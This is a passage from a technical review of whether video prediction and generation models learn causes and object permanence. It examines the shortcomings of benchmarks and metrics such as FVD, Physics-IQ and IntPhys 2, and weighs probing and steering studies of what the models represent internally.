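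Counterfactual dependence is harder because no clip shows the same moment with and without ball A. Suppose ball B moves in 90% of clips in which A arrives and in 10% of the others. A may push B, or someone outside the frame may tilt the table, which sets both balls rolling, A slightly earlier. If someone removed A from the clips in which it arrives, B would move in 10% of them under the first explanation and in 90% under the second. Both explanations give the same $P(B\mid A)$, the probability that B moves when A is seen to arrive. They differ on $P(B\mid do(A))$, the probability that B moves when someone makes A arrive regardless of its usual causes. If both explanations predict the same recorded videos, they also have the same loss.

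Real footage often contains more clues about whether A made B move. In a collision, B starts at the moment of contact, and a slower A produces a slower B. Some clips will show the table tilting when A is absent. Videos also show people pushing, dropping and blocking things, which gives a model examples of interventions even though it performs none. These examples can separate a cause from a coincidence if the person's choice doesn't depend on something hidden that also affects the outcome.

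In Kang and colleagues' simulator, the opening frames contain everything that determines the future. No hidden cause can mislead the model, so varied passive clips are enough to identify what would happen at other speeds within the range they cover. Outside that range, the model also needs a bias toward the right rule. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* presents a method that predicts video with programs. With only 10 or 100 training clips, it beat all the diffusion models on unfamiliar cases of constant motion, so the clips contained enough information for a system with more suitable assumptions.

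Some large generators may have learned more than the order in which events usually happen. *YoCausal* (2026) compared how models respond to reversed videos with and without a causal event. LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo were good at detecting reversal but poor at distinguishing the causal videos from the others, while several models from the Wan and CogVideo families made this distinction better than chance. Newer and larger models also tended to rank higher, unlike in the Cosmos comparison. But reversing a collision only tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the usual order, and a model could learn that order without learning what would happen if one ball were absent.

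The difference between imitating causes and learning them is easier to see in longer chains of events. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) finds that many current generators behave as if they were completing a script of prominent events. For example, a video can show the first and last dominoes falling but omit the pushes that connect them. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether passive video is enough to learn causes or models must act on their surroundings. A robot that pushes objects at random times would supply the missing comparison between pushing and not pushing, because nothing else in the scene determines when it pushes.

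## When the shortcuts generalise, and why common scores miss them

Ordinary test clips contain no random pushes either. On such clips, a model that has learned only which events usually follow each other can score as well as one that has learned causes. A model that continues textures and extrapolates flow can score nearly as well as one that tracks objects. These shortcuts keep working on new clips under the following conditions:

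- The test clips resemble the training clips, so the same textures, events and filming habits recur.
- The model predicts only a short way ahead, while an object's last speed and direction are still a good guide.
- The model receives the true past frames, which correct each mistake within a frame or two.
- Objects rarely go out of sight, or they return while the context window still contains frames that show them.
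- The camera moves smoothly, so the last flow predicts the next one.
- Nobody steps in to stop, remove or replace anything.

Held-out clips from the training collection usually meet most of these conditions. A robot that plans by rollout violates several of them at once, because it predicts ahead without new real frames, turns its camera and moves objects itself.

### Three clips in a hundred

Suppose 3% of the clips in a test require object permanence. A model that fails all of these clips and gets every other clip right scores 97%. If each clip offers two answers, the model guesses half of these clips correctly and scores 98.5%. A second model that gets all of these clips right but only 96% of the others scores 96.1%, so it ranks below the model without object permanence.

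A three-point drop in accuracy is also easy to mistake for chance. If two models score about 90% on separate samples of 300 clips, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Scoring the difficult clips separately would make the fault obvious, because one model would get none of them right and the other all of them. But most test sets don't label those clips, so someone has to identify them first.

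### What PSNR and consistency scores measure

Averaging over pixels shrinks the penalty further. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE})$$

A model with an error of 0.001 scores 30 decibels. In the earlier example, forgetting every hidden ball added 0.0000017 to the average error, which would lower this score to 29.993. Even on a single clip in which the ball reappears, the score would fall by only 0.15 decibels.

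Frame-consistency scores don't use the true video at all. A typical one passes each frame $x_t$ through an image network $\phi$ and averages the similarity of neighbouring frames:

$$C=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos\big(\phi(x_t),\phi(x_{t+1})\big)$$

This detects flicker and sudden colour changes, but it gives a frozen video the highest possible score. If a ball rolls behind a sofa and never comes out, every later frame shows the same sofa and matches the next one almost perfectly. The correct video, in which the ball comes out, changes more and so tends to score slightly lower.

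### Frozen videos with a good FVD

Developers of video generators often report the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares a collection of generated videos with a collection of real ones. A network called I3D turns each video into a list of features. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as the mean and covariance of these features for the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) videos,

$$\mathrm{FVD}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

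A lower Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) is better, but the formula does not compare a generated video with the real continuation of the same scene. Shuffling a model's generated continuations among the prompts would therefore not change its FVD.

In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) measured how much FVD responds to motion. They made two sets of distorted videos from real ones. One set had the same warp or blur in every frame, and the other had a new one in each frame, which made the videos flicker. Individual frames were about equally bad in both sets. FVD was only 3.6% worse for the flickering set on a collection of faces, 14 to 18% worse on four other collections, and 36% worse on time-lapse videos of the sky.

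They then removed all motion by taking 16,384 videos from each generator and repeating the first frame of each one 16 times. From these frozen videos, they selected 2,048 to make FVD as low as possible. They ran the same test with features from a VideoMAE-v2 model fine-tuned on Something-Something V2.

| Generator and dataset | Features | Moving videos | Frozen videos | Selected frozen videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
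| DIGAN, sky | I3D | 157 | 231 | 116 |
| DIGAN, sky | VideoMAE-v2 | 175 | 408 | 363 |
| TATS, sky | I3D | 126 | 280 | 126 |
| TATS, sky | VideoMAE-v2 | 213 | 376 | 353 |
| PVDM, human actions | I3D | 349 | 1,136 | 605 |
| PVDM, human actions | VideoMAE-v2 | 369 | 1,033 | 898 |

On the sky videos, frozen clips selected to minimise FVD scored as well as or better than moving clips from the same generator. This is an extreme case, since clouds move slowly and nobody normally selects videos this way. On human actions, the frozen clips scored much worse than the moving ones. But the bias also affected an ordinary comparison. A variant of the generator StyleGAN-V produced 128-frame videos whose motion had collapsed into a repeating pattern, yet it still got a better FVD than the original (173 against 191, where lower is better). When FVD was computed with VideoMAE-v2 features, the variant scored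 much worse than the original (617 against 333).

Ge and colleagues trace the bias to I3D's training on labelled human actions. To recognise someone playing the saxophone, a network only has to find the saxophone. They compared two networks of similar size trained on the same videos, and the one trained by masked reconstruction was much more sensitive to flicker than the one trained on labels. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) supports this account. In I3D's features, appearance-related directions explain more of the distance between flickering and real videos than flicker-related directions do, while the reverse is true in VideoMAE-v2's features.

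A network learned more about changes between frames from reconstruction than from action labels, despite the shortcuts that reconstruction allows. But detecting flicker is much easier than keeping track of a hidden object, and the original VideoMAE lost track of hidden balls within a second.

### Benchmarks that a list of objects can solve

Researchers also judge video models by how well their features support action recognition. Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*, tested how much of this task requires seeing any action. A vision-language model described eight frames of each video, and a language model reduced the descriptions to a list of visible objects. A text model then predicted the action from the list alone, first without training on the dataset and then with a linear classifier trained on the dataset. The team marked a test clip as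 solvable from objects if nine such classifiers all predicted its action correctly.

| Dataset | Accuracy from objects, untrained | Accuracy from objects, trained | Clips solvable from objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 63.3% | 80.3% | 73% |
| Kinetics-400 | 45.9% | 60.7% | 55% |
| Moments in Time | 21.0% | 27.8% | 24% |
| Something-Something V2 | 5.3% | 13.6% | 7% |

The order of events added little. With fuller descriptions of Kinetics-400 videos, the text model scored 48.0% both from all eight frames in order and from the single most helpful frame. That frame was chosen with hindsight, though, and the middle frame alone gave 39.7%. The descriptions came from still images, so they left out most of the motion that a video model could use.

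Shvetsova and colleagues removed the clips that can be classified by their objects alone and tested video models on the rest. On Kinetics-400, one model's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 71.9% and another's from 61.4% to 36.9%. Some drop is unavoidable, because the remaining clips are probably harder in other ways too.

A model can also recognise many actions from the background alone. In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) tested a video transformer that recognised the action in 91.8% of UCF101 clips. When software erased the people and filled in the background, the model kept 69.2% of that accuracy. It kept only 28.9% when the people were left in front of a plain colour, although such pictures also look unlike anything in its training. For 13 actions that humans find hard to recognise without several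 frames, the model kept even more of its accuracy with the people erased, 79.4%.

These tests were run on classifiers, but they also matter when recognition scores are used to judge video prediction models. A model could score higher on UCF101 or Kinetics-400 by getting better at recognising objects and settings, without learning anything about motion. Gains on Something-Something V2 are better evidence of learning about motion, because few of its clips can be classified from objects alone.

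Written questions create another shortcut. Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026), in *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, warn that a model can answer questions about pouring, sliding or collisions from regularities in the text, yet fail to locate the event. In their benchmark, they therefore ask models what happened, when and where, and repeat the questions with frames shuffled, altered or masked. *Video-Index* (2026) audits 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks for shortcuts, using up to 300 questions from each.

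### Real experiments with a second take

A more direct test of a video generator is to film an experiment, show the generator the beginning and compare its continuation with what happened. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, built a benchmark of this kind called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 scenarios, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three fixed positions. The generator receives either the first three seconds or a single frame from just before the main event, and produces the next five seconds.

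Real events vary too, so they filmed everything twice. The difference between the two takes sets the ceiling for the score. A program marks the pixels that change and measures how far the real and generated movement overlap. Three overlap scores cover where movement happens, where and when it happens, and how much happens at each place. For the first of these, with $M$ as the map of all pixels that changed at any time,

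$$\text{Spatial IoU}=\frac{|M_{\text{real}}\cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}}\cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

The fourth component is mean squared error. The final score combines all four components and gives two real takes a score of 100. The spatial overlap between those takes is only 0.678, so it would be unreasonable to expect a perfect match. A frozen video could do well on FVD, but it scores zero on all three overlap measures.

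VideoPoet had the highest physics score of the eight generators, 29.5, when it was given several frames. To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video and asked it to pick the generated one. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, which made Sora's videos the most realistic by this measure. Yet Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0. Across the eight generators, the correlation between realism and physics scores was −0.46, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.249).

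Eight generators are too few to show that realism and physical accuracy are unrelated in general, and Sora accounts for most of the negative correlation in this result. Without Sora, the published figures give a weak positive correlation of about 0.2. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles despite instructions to keep the camera still. The individual failures are clearer evidence that a video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. When a burning match went into water, Runway Gen 3 generated a realistic sequence in which a candle appeared and lit up.

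Scores have risen a lot since then. *Cosmos 3* reports 43.8 for its largest model when it starts from one image and 59.7 when it starts from a video, about twice VideoPoet's score. Generating several videos and choosing the best with a scoring model raised these results to 48.9 and 63.4. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) notes that developers now target the benchmark, and some methods optimise for it directly. The revised version improves the prompts, removes image artefacts that the program had counted as movement, and scores each sample separately.

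*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (October 2026) reports both the original and the revised score for six setups of its fine-tuned models. The two scores never differ by more than 1.4 points, and they rank the models in the same order. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. Expanding the prompt raised one model's original score from 35.0 to 43.0. An improvement of a few points may therefore reflect a better prompt as much as better physics.

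Physics-IQ removes some shortcuts. Its cameras are fixed, so a model can't benefit from extrapolating a pan, and predicting the typical outcome works poorly in its more unusual scenes. But three of the four components of its score record only where pixels change, so the wrong object moving in the right place still counts towards the score. Stable Video Diffusion invented objects and moved them implausibly, yet its spatial overlap was close to that of several other models.

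### When prediction error follows the fall

The scoring model used to choose among the Cosmos 3 videos comes from a method that judges physical plausibility with a latent world model. Such methods assume that a model's prediction error is higher when an event breaks physical laws. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested this assumption with V-JEPA 2.

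In the rendered scenes, a sphere falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, and in each case it either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and falling further only through the gap. Because both movements appear with both supports, whether a movement is possible depends only on the support.

The design covers 256 arrangements of sphere size, starting position, camera and colour. V-JEPA 2's predictor received the first 12 of 48 frames, which end about 0.2 seconds before the sphere reaches the platform. Its error was the average difference between the features it predicted for the remaining frames and the actual ones.

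In both scenes, the average error was higher when the sphere stopped. The difference was 0.0069 over the gap, where stopping was impossible, and 0.0067 on the platform, where not stopping was impossible. The error therefore depended on the sphere's path and not on whether that path was possible.

A predictor that simply continued the fall would produce this pattern. Hristov and colleagues don't establish that this is the cause. The features of a stopped sphere may instead be harder to predict. Either way, averaging the results from the two scenes would hide the problem because the differences almost cancel.

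They also tested whether one error threshold could separate possible from impossible events. They chose the threshold using 24 other arrangements and applied it unchanged. Balanced accuracy averages the share of impossible clips the threshold catches and the share of possible clips it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

| Scene | Possible clips flagged as impossible | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy |
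|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
| Both | 68.9% | 23.2% | 53.9% |

A researcher who tested only the gap would have concluded that V-JEPA 2 detects impossible events fairly well. Shifting the hue by 30 degrees throughout the clip lowered the overall figure slightly, to 52.4%.

In their further experiments, prediction error also changed for reasons other than physics. On Physion++, a collection of simulated physical interactions, they replaced short windows of video with a single repeated frame. On average, about 84% of the original windows had no higher error than their frozen versions, even though nothing happens in a frozen window. Shifting the hue or darkening the picture for a whole window lowered the error. However, the encoder in this experiment processed the whole window, including the part to be predicted, so the error doesn't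 measure how well the model forecasts from past frames alone.

In a simulated task where an agent pushes a block, reversing the action in the input raised the error of all three models tested, so they did use the actions they received. But a 60-degree hue change raised the error about 16 times as much as a mismatched action did for DINO-WM, and 6 times as much for JEPA-WM. Some increase is reasonable, because a sudden colour change is itself unexpected and colours identify the agent and the block in this task.

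Hristov and colleagues trained two linear probes on features of IntPhys 2 videos. One had to identify whether a video was original, hue-shifted, darkened or partly recoloured, and the other whether the event it showed was possible.

| Features | Appearance (chance 25%) | Possible or impossible (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 97.7% | 57.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 95.3% | 49.2% |
| Simple colour and frame-difference statistics | 79.1% | 50.0% |

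Appearance is clearly easier to read out than physical plausibility, but the result for simple statistics shows that the two tasks aren't equally hard. V-JEPA 2's 57.9% is modest evidence that its features contain some information about physical plausibility. On the original videos alone, it scored 54.8%, and its advantage over the simple statistics there could be chance.

These results limit what prediction error can show, but they don't prove that V-JEPA 2 lacks physical knowledge. The falling-sphere videos come from one family of rendered scenes, with a few cameras and colours. Using a latent world model to choose videos also raised physics scores for Cosmos 3, so such a model can still help rank videos of the same scene.

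### Moving cameras and richer scenes

IntPhys 2 crosses events in the same way, but with hidden objects. In its scene with the silver ball and the brick, a model that always assigns higher surprise to a change of course gets one pair right and the other wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, however large the difference in surprise.

Bordes and colleagues made 1,416 videos with a game engine. In each video, something goes out of view, either because an object moves behind another or because the camera turns away and back. The backgrounds range from plain rooms with coloured shapes to detailed scenes with realistic objects, and many of the occlusions last longer than in earlier benchmarks. The original V-JEPA, with a newer way of encoding positions, scored 98.3% on IntPhys but 53.8% on these videos. VideoMAE-v2 fell from 59.4% to 53.8%.

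These low scores may still overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues reported the best of about a dozen runs for most of them. The best of a dozen independent rounds of random guessing on the 506 pairs would score about 53.6% on average. Runs of the same model aren't independent, so the advantage from picking the best is probably smaller, but 53.8% is still hard to distinguish from luck. V-JEPA 2 scored higher, at 57.5%. It scored 56.4% in a single run on a separate held-out set, where people scored 92.4%. That set has 172 pairs, so the standard error of the model's score is nearly four points.

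It isn't clear which change made IntPhys 2 so much harder. Camera movement can't fully explain it, because models also scored near chance when the camera was fixed, and both V-JEPA models did somewhat better when it moved. Bordes and colleagues say the greater demand on short-term memory probably contributed, but realism, scene variety and occlusion length also changed at the same time. High accuracy on the older benchmark was also doubtful evidence of object permanence, because V-JEPA 2 improved there after training that taught it little about hidden moving objects.

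### Which design removes which shortcut

*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer et al., 2025) tests question-answering models by pairing each video with a nearly identical one that has the same question but the opposite answer. A model earns credit only if it gets both right. A model that answers from the text alone gives the same answer twice, so it always fails. Random guessing succeeds on 25% of pairs.

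A pair counts as correct only if the answers for both videos are right. People scored 92.9%, and the best open model at the time scored 40.2%. A model that could answer about 20% of the pairs and guessed the rest would get the same result. If each video counted separately, that model would score about 60%, which looks much more like partial understanding. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the pairs as covering robot interactions, first-person video and tests from cognitive science. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) adapts the task for video encoders that cannot answer questions by using a probe to judge physical plausibility, and keeps the rule that both videos must be right.

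Each design removes a particular shortcut and leaves others open:

| Design | Shortcut it removes | What a model can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Discard questions solvable from text, one frame or shuffled frames | Guessing from wording, objects or setting | Typical motions and camera habits |
| Build possible and impossible films from the same frames (IntPhys) | Preferring certain pictures | Familiarity with simple rendered scenes |
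| Show each movement where it is possible and where it is not (Hristov and colleagues, IntPhys 2) | Preferring one trajectory | Visual differences between the scenes |
| Require both answers in a minimal pair (Krojer et al.) | Favouring one answer | A visible detail that gives away the answer |
| Film unusual events with a fixed camera (Physics-IQ) | Replaying typical outcomes and extrapolating camera motion | Moving the wrong thing in the right place |

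*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* recommends the first and fourth kinds of control because overall accuracy doesn't show which evidence a model used. To test memory, a benchmark also has to remove an object before the cover closes, as the coin experiments did, or let the object change while out of view, as the tests with interrupted views did.

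## Whether knowledge of objects is present inside the models

A generator that draws a ball passing through a barrier may still contain information about what should have happened. Several recent studies have found such information with probes, and this is the strongest evidence against the view that video models learn only shortcuts. How strong it is depends on which of these claims a study supports:

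- The information is readable. A probe can predict a fact about the scene from the model's activations.
- The model uses the information. If researchers change it and leave everything else alone, the model's own prediction changes to match.
- The information survives in the output. The ball that rolled behind the sofa comes out again in the generated video.

A successful probe establishes only that information is readable.

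### Running a generator backwards

A video generator normally starts from noise, so it has no internal states for a clip that already exists. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* obtains approximate ones by running the generator in reverse. In a flow-matching model, the network outputs a velocity $v$, the direction in which the noisy video code $Z_t$ should move to become cleaner. Starting from the clean code of a benchmark clip at $t=1$, the method takes small steps the other way until it reaches noise at $t=0$:

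$$Z_{t-h}=Z_t-h\,v(Z_t,t)$$

Running the model forwards again from this noise reproduces the clip with minor flaws. As the model runs, the researchers record the output of every transformer block, average it over all positions and frames, and train a linear probe on each block's average to separate possible clips from impossible ones.

Three video generators were tested on IntPhys and on InfLevel, a similar collection of possible and impossible events. Halfway between noise and clean video, probes on Wan-1.3B were right 81.27% of the time, averaged over its blocks, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. The other two generators, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, also beat every V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE encoder in the comparison. Linear probes on the compressed video code that the generators take as input scored 50%, the same as guessing. So the generators had made plausibility much easier for probes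 to read, although nobody had trained them to judge it.

The generators also encoded a ball's position and velocity. On Kang and colleagues' simulated clips of a thrown ball, linear probes recovered the starting position almost perfectly and explained 88 to 99% of the variation in starting velocity. However, both quantities are visible in the clip, and a model needs them to draw the ball in every frame.

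Every model scored between roughly 55% and 68% on the more realistic scenes of IntPhys 2, and the generators did about as well as the encoders. What the probes found in the simpler films was much harder to detect in these scenes.

### What was already in the compressed code

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) disputes that the chance-level result for the compressed code shows that the transformer built the information itself. In the reversed run, the network computes its activations from the clean code and the prompt, so the activations can't contain any information about the clip that those two lack. They can only put that information in a form that is easier to read with a linear probe.

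The averaged code is also a poor baseline. Suppose one patch of the picture has brightness 0, 0, 1, 1 over four frames because an object arrives and stays. In another clip, the patch has brightness 0, 1, 0, 1 because the object appears, vanishes and reappears. The brightness averages 0.5 in both clips, so a probe on the average can't distinguish them. The signed changes between frames add up to 1 in both clips, but their absolute values add up to 1 in the first and 3 in the second.

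Ghorbani divided Wan's compressed code for each IntPhys film into a 4 by 4 grid and measured how much each cell changed between frames. A linear probe on these measurements identified the possible film in 77.9% of matched pairs. Adding the grid's ordinary features raised this to 79.6%, while the same probe trained on shuffled labels averaged 49.9%. Information about where and when the picture changed was therefore enough to identify the possible film in most pairs, without any representation of objects.

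This does not explain all of the generator's result. Ghorbani's probe was only 62.1% accurate when classifying each film on its own, well below the 81.27% for Wan's transformer. The two figures are not directly comparable because the higher one also includes InfLevel, but the transformer probably still captures more than local changes.

### The depth at which plausibility becomes readable

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of the V-JEPA 2 encoders and the largest VideoMAE-v2. About a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy on IntPhys jumped from near chance to roughly 85–95%. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar transition, but smaller versions did not show it reliably.

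This pattern affects the comparison with Wan. A model that scored 50% in the first third of its layers and 85% in the rest would average 73%, close to the figure for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. Wan's best block scored 88.9%, so the generators may lead largely because plausibility can be read from more of their blocks.

Joseph and colleagues also rendered videos of a single ball with controlled motion. Probes could decode the ball's speed and acceleration from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about the layer where plausibility became decodable. The ability to distinguish shuffled videos from normal ones emerged at a similar depth, while object counting and action recognition did not follow this pattern. The layers around this depth seem to combine information over time, which is necessary for following an object but also useful for detecting any sequence that is out of order.

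Joseph and colleagues found little sign that the encoder stores an object's direction once and reuses it to decide whether the object's path was possible, as a physics simulator might. The subspace that their plausibility probes used overlapped with the one for direction by only 7 to 13%, no more than for random subspaces. After the transition, the ball's direction was also readable from patches across the picture, not just those containing the ball. They conclude that the encoders use distributed, task-specific representations. These could still meet the definition of an object concept, but they make it harder to argue that all the successful probes rely on one shared concept.

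### How the choice of probe changes the answer

The probes so far were mostly linear. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* compares a linear probe on averaged activations with a small attention network that receives the activations for each patch and time separately. On IntPhys 2, a scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, so random scoring would get about 17% of scenes right. On the minimal pairs of Krojer et al., random guessing would get 25% right. The table gives the percentage correct for each model's best layer.

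| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attention | Minimal pairs, linear | Minimal pairs, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

VideoMAE ranks last on IntPhys 2 with a linear probe and first with the attention probe. A ranking of training methods based on either probe alone would be unreliable, especially since the IntPhys 2 test set has only 51 scenes, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about seven points.

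The higher scores have two possible explanations. The attention probe may use information that averaging destroyed, such as which patch contained the ball at each moment. Or the probe may have learned from labelled examples to compare the ball's position before and after it was hidden. In that case the frozen model has only recorded what was visible, and the ability to judge it comes from training the probe.

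The generator did worst of the six with the attention probe, whereas *The Invisible Hand of Physics* ranks generators first. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* used longer clips, the reversed run and, for its main comparison, easier films. When the reversed run took 20 steps instead of 100, the reproduced clips still looked right, but Wan's probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the information lies along the generator's exact path from noise to video. A simpler possibility is that large steps put the network into states it doesn't normally reach, which makes its activations harder to read.

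### Ruling out other cues

One control in the comparison of probes was to retrain the attention probe on shuffled labels. VideoMAE's score on IntPhys 2 fell from 76.5% with the correct labels in that run to 13.7%, so the probe wasn't succeeding just because it was flexible enough to fit any labels. This control can't rule out a superficial cue that correlates with the correct labels, such as a sudden local change in every impossible clip.

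Repeating one frame for the whole clip lowered the scores of all the models, so a single frame was not enough. Shuffling the frames lowered most of the scores too, but V-JEPA 2.1's score on IntPhys 2 stayed the same with both the linear and the attention probe. Object permanence depends on order, because a ball has to go behind the sofa before it comes out. The probes on that model must therefore have used information that takes several frames to show but doesn't depend on their order.

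Test clips also often resemble the clips used to train the probe. The adapted minimal pairs come from a few families of experiments that appear in both training and test, so a probe could learn what a violation looks like in each family. Training it on one kind of violation and testing it on another, in scenes from a different renderer, would be a harder test. Researchers should also train a separate probe on simple measurements of change, as Ghorbani's result shows, and keep all versions of a scene together in either the training set or the test set.

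### Testing whether the model uses the information

To show that a model uses information, researchers have to intervene. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* does this by adding noise to one block of Wan at a time while the model generates a video:

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha\,\sigma(h)\odot\epsilon$$

Here $h$ is the block's output, $\sigma(h)$ its typical size, $\epsilon$ random noise and $\alpha$ the noise strength. The researchers then run the resulting video backwards and score its plausibility with their trained probes. Adding noise to blocks 3 to 5 reduced plausibility most, although block 22 was the easiest to read.

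One explanation is that early blocks set up physical structure and later blocks make it easier to read out. But noise in an early block disturbs everything computed after it, including textures and shapes, so early blocks might matter most for any property of the video. The judge is also a probe that the same team trained, and its scores could reflect ordinary damage to the video. Separating these effects would require showing that the noise harms physical plausibility more than it harms picture quality, preferably with human raters. The paper describes its results as correlational.

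Joseph and colleagues intervened more selectively, stopping the network from attending to nearby moments in the layers where plausibility becomes readable. Accuracy at judging plausibility fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at classifying photographs fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. Blocking attention to nearby places lowered plausibility accuracy to 62.2% and barely affected photograph classification. These connections evidently help to produce the information that the probe reads. The experiment doesn't establish whether the model uses that information to predict missing video, because the researchers again measured the effect with probes.

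*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* makes the boldest claim about whether models use the information they encode. It reports control over the "physical expectations" of a small VideoMAE. The method trains a linear probe on layer 5 to detect impossible clips, then adds a multiple of the probe's weights $w$ to the activations. At a strength of 5, the average probability that a clip was impossible rose from 0.595 to 1, or fell to 0 when the sign was reversed.

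The same layer-5 probe supplies both the direction and the measurement, however. If its score is $w\cdot h+b$, adding the direction gives

$$w\cdot\Big(h+\alpha\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\Big)+b=(w\cdot h+b)+\alpha\lVert w\rVert$$

The probe's score has to rise by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$ whatever the probe has learned, so a probe trained on random labels would be just as easy to steer. The paper also reports that the method has no effect in layers 6 to 11 and concludes that physics is localised earlier. But the network computes layer 5 before those layers, so changing them can't affect a measurement at layer 5.

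The probe's accuracy was already 69.8% after the first block and peaked at 70.1%, which suggests that the probe may depend on fairly simple features. A better test would pass the steered activations to VideoMAE's decoder and check whether the predicted pixels change, for example whether a hidden ball disappears.

Steering may also need more than one direction in activation space. Joseph and colleagues tried to change a ball's direction of motion by editing the activations, and they too measured success with a probe. Pushing along a single probe direction left an error of more than 80 degrees. Pushing along all of the dozens of directions that their probes had found reduced the error to less than half a degree.

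### Whether the information reaches the output

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* claims in its subtitle that video diffusion models "Know More Than They Show". Supporting this claim requires examining a model's output as carefully as the information inside it. Ghorbani did this with models that generate human movement. Their output is a moving skeleton, so a program can compute balance and falling speed exactly. These models also produce an estimate of the finished movement at every step of noise removal.

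Information about balance that seemed to be hidden inside one model, MDM, was also present in its output. A fifth of the way through generating a movement, a linear probe on MDM's best layer predicted the final movement's balance with an $R^2$ of 0.838, while computing balance directly from the model's own estimate of that movement gave only 0.783. Ghorbani then trained equally flexible probes on the layer and the estimate. The estimate scored 0.889 and the layer 0.863, and using both together gave no improvement. The direct calculation had missed some of the information in the estimate.

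The one clear exception was that, early in the process, the layers helped to predict how fast a jumping body would fall, raising $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.43. By 60% of the way through, the gain was below 0.02. A model can therefore contain information that its current estimate doesn't yet show, but here the advantage was small and temporary. Video generators may behave differently, because moving skeletons are much simpler than videos of several objects and are never hidden behind other things.

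A model's outputs can be evidence of object knowledge without any probing of its internals. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues gave Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction for tasks it had not been specifically trained to do, such as outlining objects, removing backgrounds and showing a robot hand opening a jar. On 50 photographs with one to three large objects each, Veo 3's outlines overlapped the true ones by 74%, about as much as those of a specialised image editor. This result is hard to explain by texture continuation alone, because the model had to separate whole objects from their surroundings on request.

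But the criteria were generous. The 74% uses the best frame from the best of ten attempts, chosen by comparison with the correct answer. For each task they judged by eye, the researchers made 12 videos and took even one success as a sign that the model had the ability. A model that succeeds in only 10% of its videos would pass this test 72% of the time ($1-0.9^{12}$). These criteria are reasonable for finding out what a model can do at all, but they are weak evidence of what it usually does. A language model also rewrites the instructions before the video generator receives them, so it may contribute to some of the answers.

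A model can outline an object in view without remembering it when it is hidden. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Veo 3 rarely continued a process that was hidden from view.

### How both sets of results can be right

Most of the probes are run on finished clips. If a screen drops and the ball behind it is gone, the activations can reflect that the picture changed unusually. A generator, however, has to draw the ball before any frame shows whether it is still there. Detecting an implausible outcome is easier than predicting the right one, so a model's activations could support a good plausibility probe even if the ball disappears from the video it generates.

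The probe also learns only from plausibility labels, while the generator's loss depends far more on textures and camera motion than on a hidden ball. The network may therefore contain some information about the ball, but training has given that information little influence over the picture. Similarly, in Xie and Alanwar's tests, V-JEPA 2's encoder retained the boxed ball that its predictor lost.

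The loss-share account predicts part of what the probes find. A visible object's position and speed affect the error in almost every frame, and linear probes read them very well. But the account would not easily explain evidence that ordinary training produces a working memory of hidden objects. Getting such evidence would take a different experiment. Researchers could take a clip in which a cup carries a ball to a new place, use a probe to find where the generator's activations encode the ball's position before the cup lifts, and change only that encoded position. If the generated ball then appeared under a different cup and the rest of the scene stayed the same, the model would be using the position the probe had read.

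## What changes when models predict features or objects instead of pixels

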